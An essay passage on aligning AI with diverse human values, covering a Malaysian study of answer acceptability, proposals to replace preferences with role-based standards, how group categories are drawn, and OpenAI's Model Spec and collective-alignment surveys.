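People may prefer different answers and still find the same answer acceptable. Chua and colleagues tested for this overlap by asking 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable, rather than which was best. The prompts came from themes in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two people. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three people accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business norms. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the second.

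The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, each answer would have had majority support 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The result is similar when all three people must accept an answer: 21% of prompts had at least two such answers, against an expected 18%. The study therefore shows that people readily accept more than one answer, but not that particular answers are especially likely to win broad acceptance.

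The result from Chua and colleagues doesn't show that different communities accept the same answers, because people were assigned to prompts at random and two supporters of an answer might come from the same ethnic group or region. Researchers could test this better by recruiting enough people from each community and looking for answers that most members of every community accept.

It would still be useful to ask users whether they find an answer acceptable, as well as which answer they prefer. If some users want short answers and others want long ones, a medium-length answer may win many comparisons, but this doesn't show whether people find it good enough. In the care home case, both sides might accept an answer that covers the father's safety, his wishes and the family's capacity to care for him. The joke is a harder case because "insulting" and "harmless" contradict each other. Both sides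 might accept an explanation of the dispute, but the moderator would still have to decide whether the joke stays up.

### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether developers should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They challenge three common assumptions: that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. They propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

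Inconsistent answers support their doubts. Annotators gave conflicting scores to identical greetings, and some defended choices they hadn't made, so a recorded preference may not reflect a settled value. Someone who favors relying on preferences could reply that this is a reason to ask better questions. Ignoring people's choices might also let experts impose their own values in the name of a standard.

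Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to avoid that danger by requiring agreement among the people affected. But people will have conflicting preferences about standards too, and if negotiation fails, they will need a vote or some other way to combine those preferences. The best reply is that people may agree about an adviser's role even when they disagree about the right answer. Relatives who disagree about care homes might all expect a good adviser to ask about the father's condition, explain the alternatives and leave the decision to the family. The father's interests would then count even if the user ignored them, because a good adviser considers them.

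An assistant's role is to adapt the length of its answers to the user. An adviser to moderators would apply the forum's rules to the joke and explain how members of the minority are likely to react. But roles don't settle everything. A friend might say outright that the joke is cruel, while a librarian would not, and people have had little time to agree on which of them a general-purpose chatbot should resemble.

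### Who counts as a group

Worst-group training, steerable models and rules against insults all depend on a list of groups, and the choice of list can decide the result. Chua and colleagues note that people commonly divide Malaysian society into Malay, Chinese, Indian and "Other", which includes many different indigenous communities. Suppose a joke is about one of these communities, and 10 of the 100 annotators in "Other" belong to it. If all 10 find the joke insulting, along with 18 of the remaining 90, the figure for "Other" is 28%. A developer who looked only at the four categories would conclude that people in "Other" generally don't mind the joke.

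Narrower categories would reveal the problem, but each would have less data. Shared opinions aren't enough to decide where to draw the boundaries, because a group can matter for its legal status or a history of discrimination even if its members hold different views.

In the case of the joke, members of the minority may know things that other annotators don't, such as how people have used similar jokes against them. This is a reason to give their judgments more weight. But doing so could let a few people speak for the whole group, or give the group a veto over what others may say. A moderator can reduce both risks by asking several members and treating their answers as strong but not decisive evidence.

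Developers now draw many of these lines themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits hateful content about protected groups. It lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc." In one example, a user wants a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model should write it without the exclusion. If the advertisement excludes parents, the model should write it as requested, although US housing law protects families with children in many situations. The rule also covers any language that demeans a protected group, but people can disagree about whether a particular joke does so.

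### What OpenAI does

OpenAI's approach is close to personalisation within limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and outside developers can't change, from defaults, which they can. Tone and style are defaults that a model may adapt to cues in the conversation. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but they change only if someone explicitly asks, so the model shouldn't drift towards a user's opinions just because it has inferred them.

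Under these rules, the model can freely adjust the length of its answers. It should discuss the care home objectively unless the user asks for a particular point of view. It can analyse the joke for the moderator, but a hard rule forbids it from writing hateful jokes of its own. OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the text.

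OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5–20 prompts on subjects where values differ. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

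The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public supports the Spec. Participants never read it, and all of them could read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, and acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. The company focused on preferences that participants shared, and left their disagreements for future research.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or as infeasible. The October 2025 version of the Spec includes an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people as harmful and lacking scientific support. The example may reflect the survey, since criticism of pseudoscience was one area of disagreement. The same version kept the restriction on erotica.

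A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted only the advantages, while others wanted the model to point out male dominance and drawbacks for women. In another prompt, a manager asked for a legal way to avoid hiring women. Some participants wanted a neutral tone, while others wanted a clear moral objection.

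The full dataset preserves these conflicts. A condensed version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and for the manager's question it omits both the neutral tone and the moral objection. Hitzig and colleagues say that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a test on new answers, scores based on the criteria predicted a little over 60% of individual choices and about 75% of the crowd's combined rankings. Part of that difference is expected, because combining many people's rankings removes some of their inconsistency as well as their disagreements.

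OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults that reflect different values. For now, its employees write the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. When they reviewed the proposals from the 2025 survey, they weighed public preferences against safety policy, planned products and risks such as mass political persuasion, which the survey hadn't asked participants to consider.
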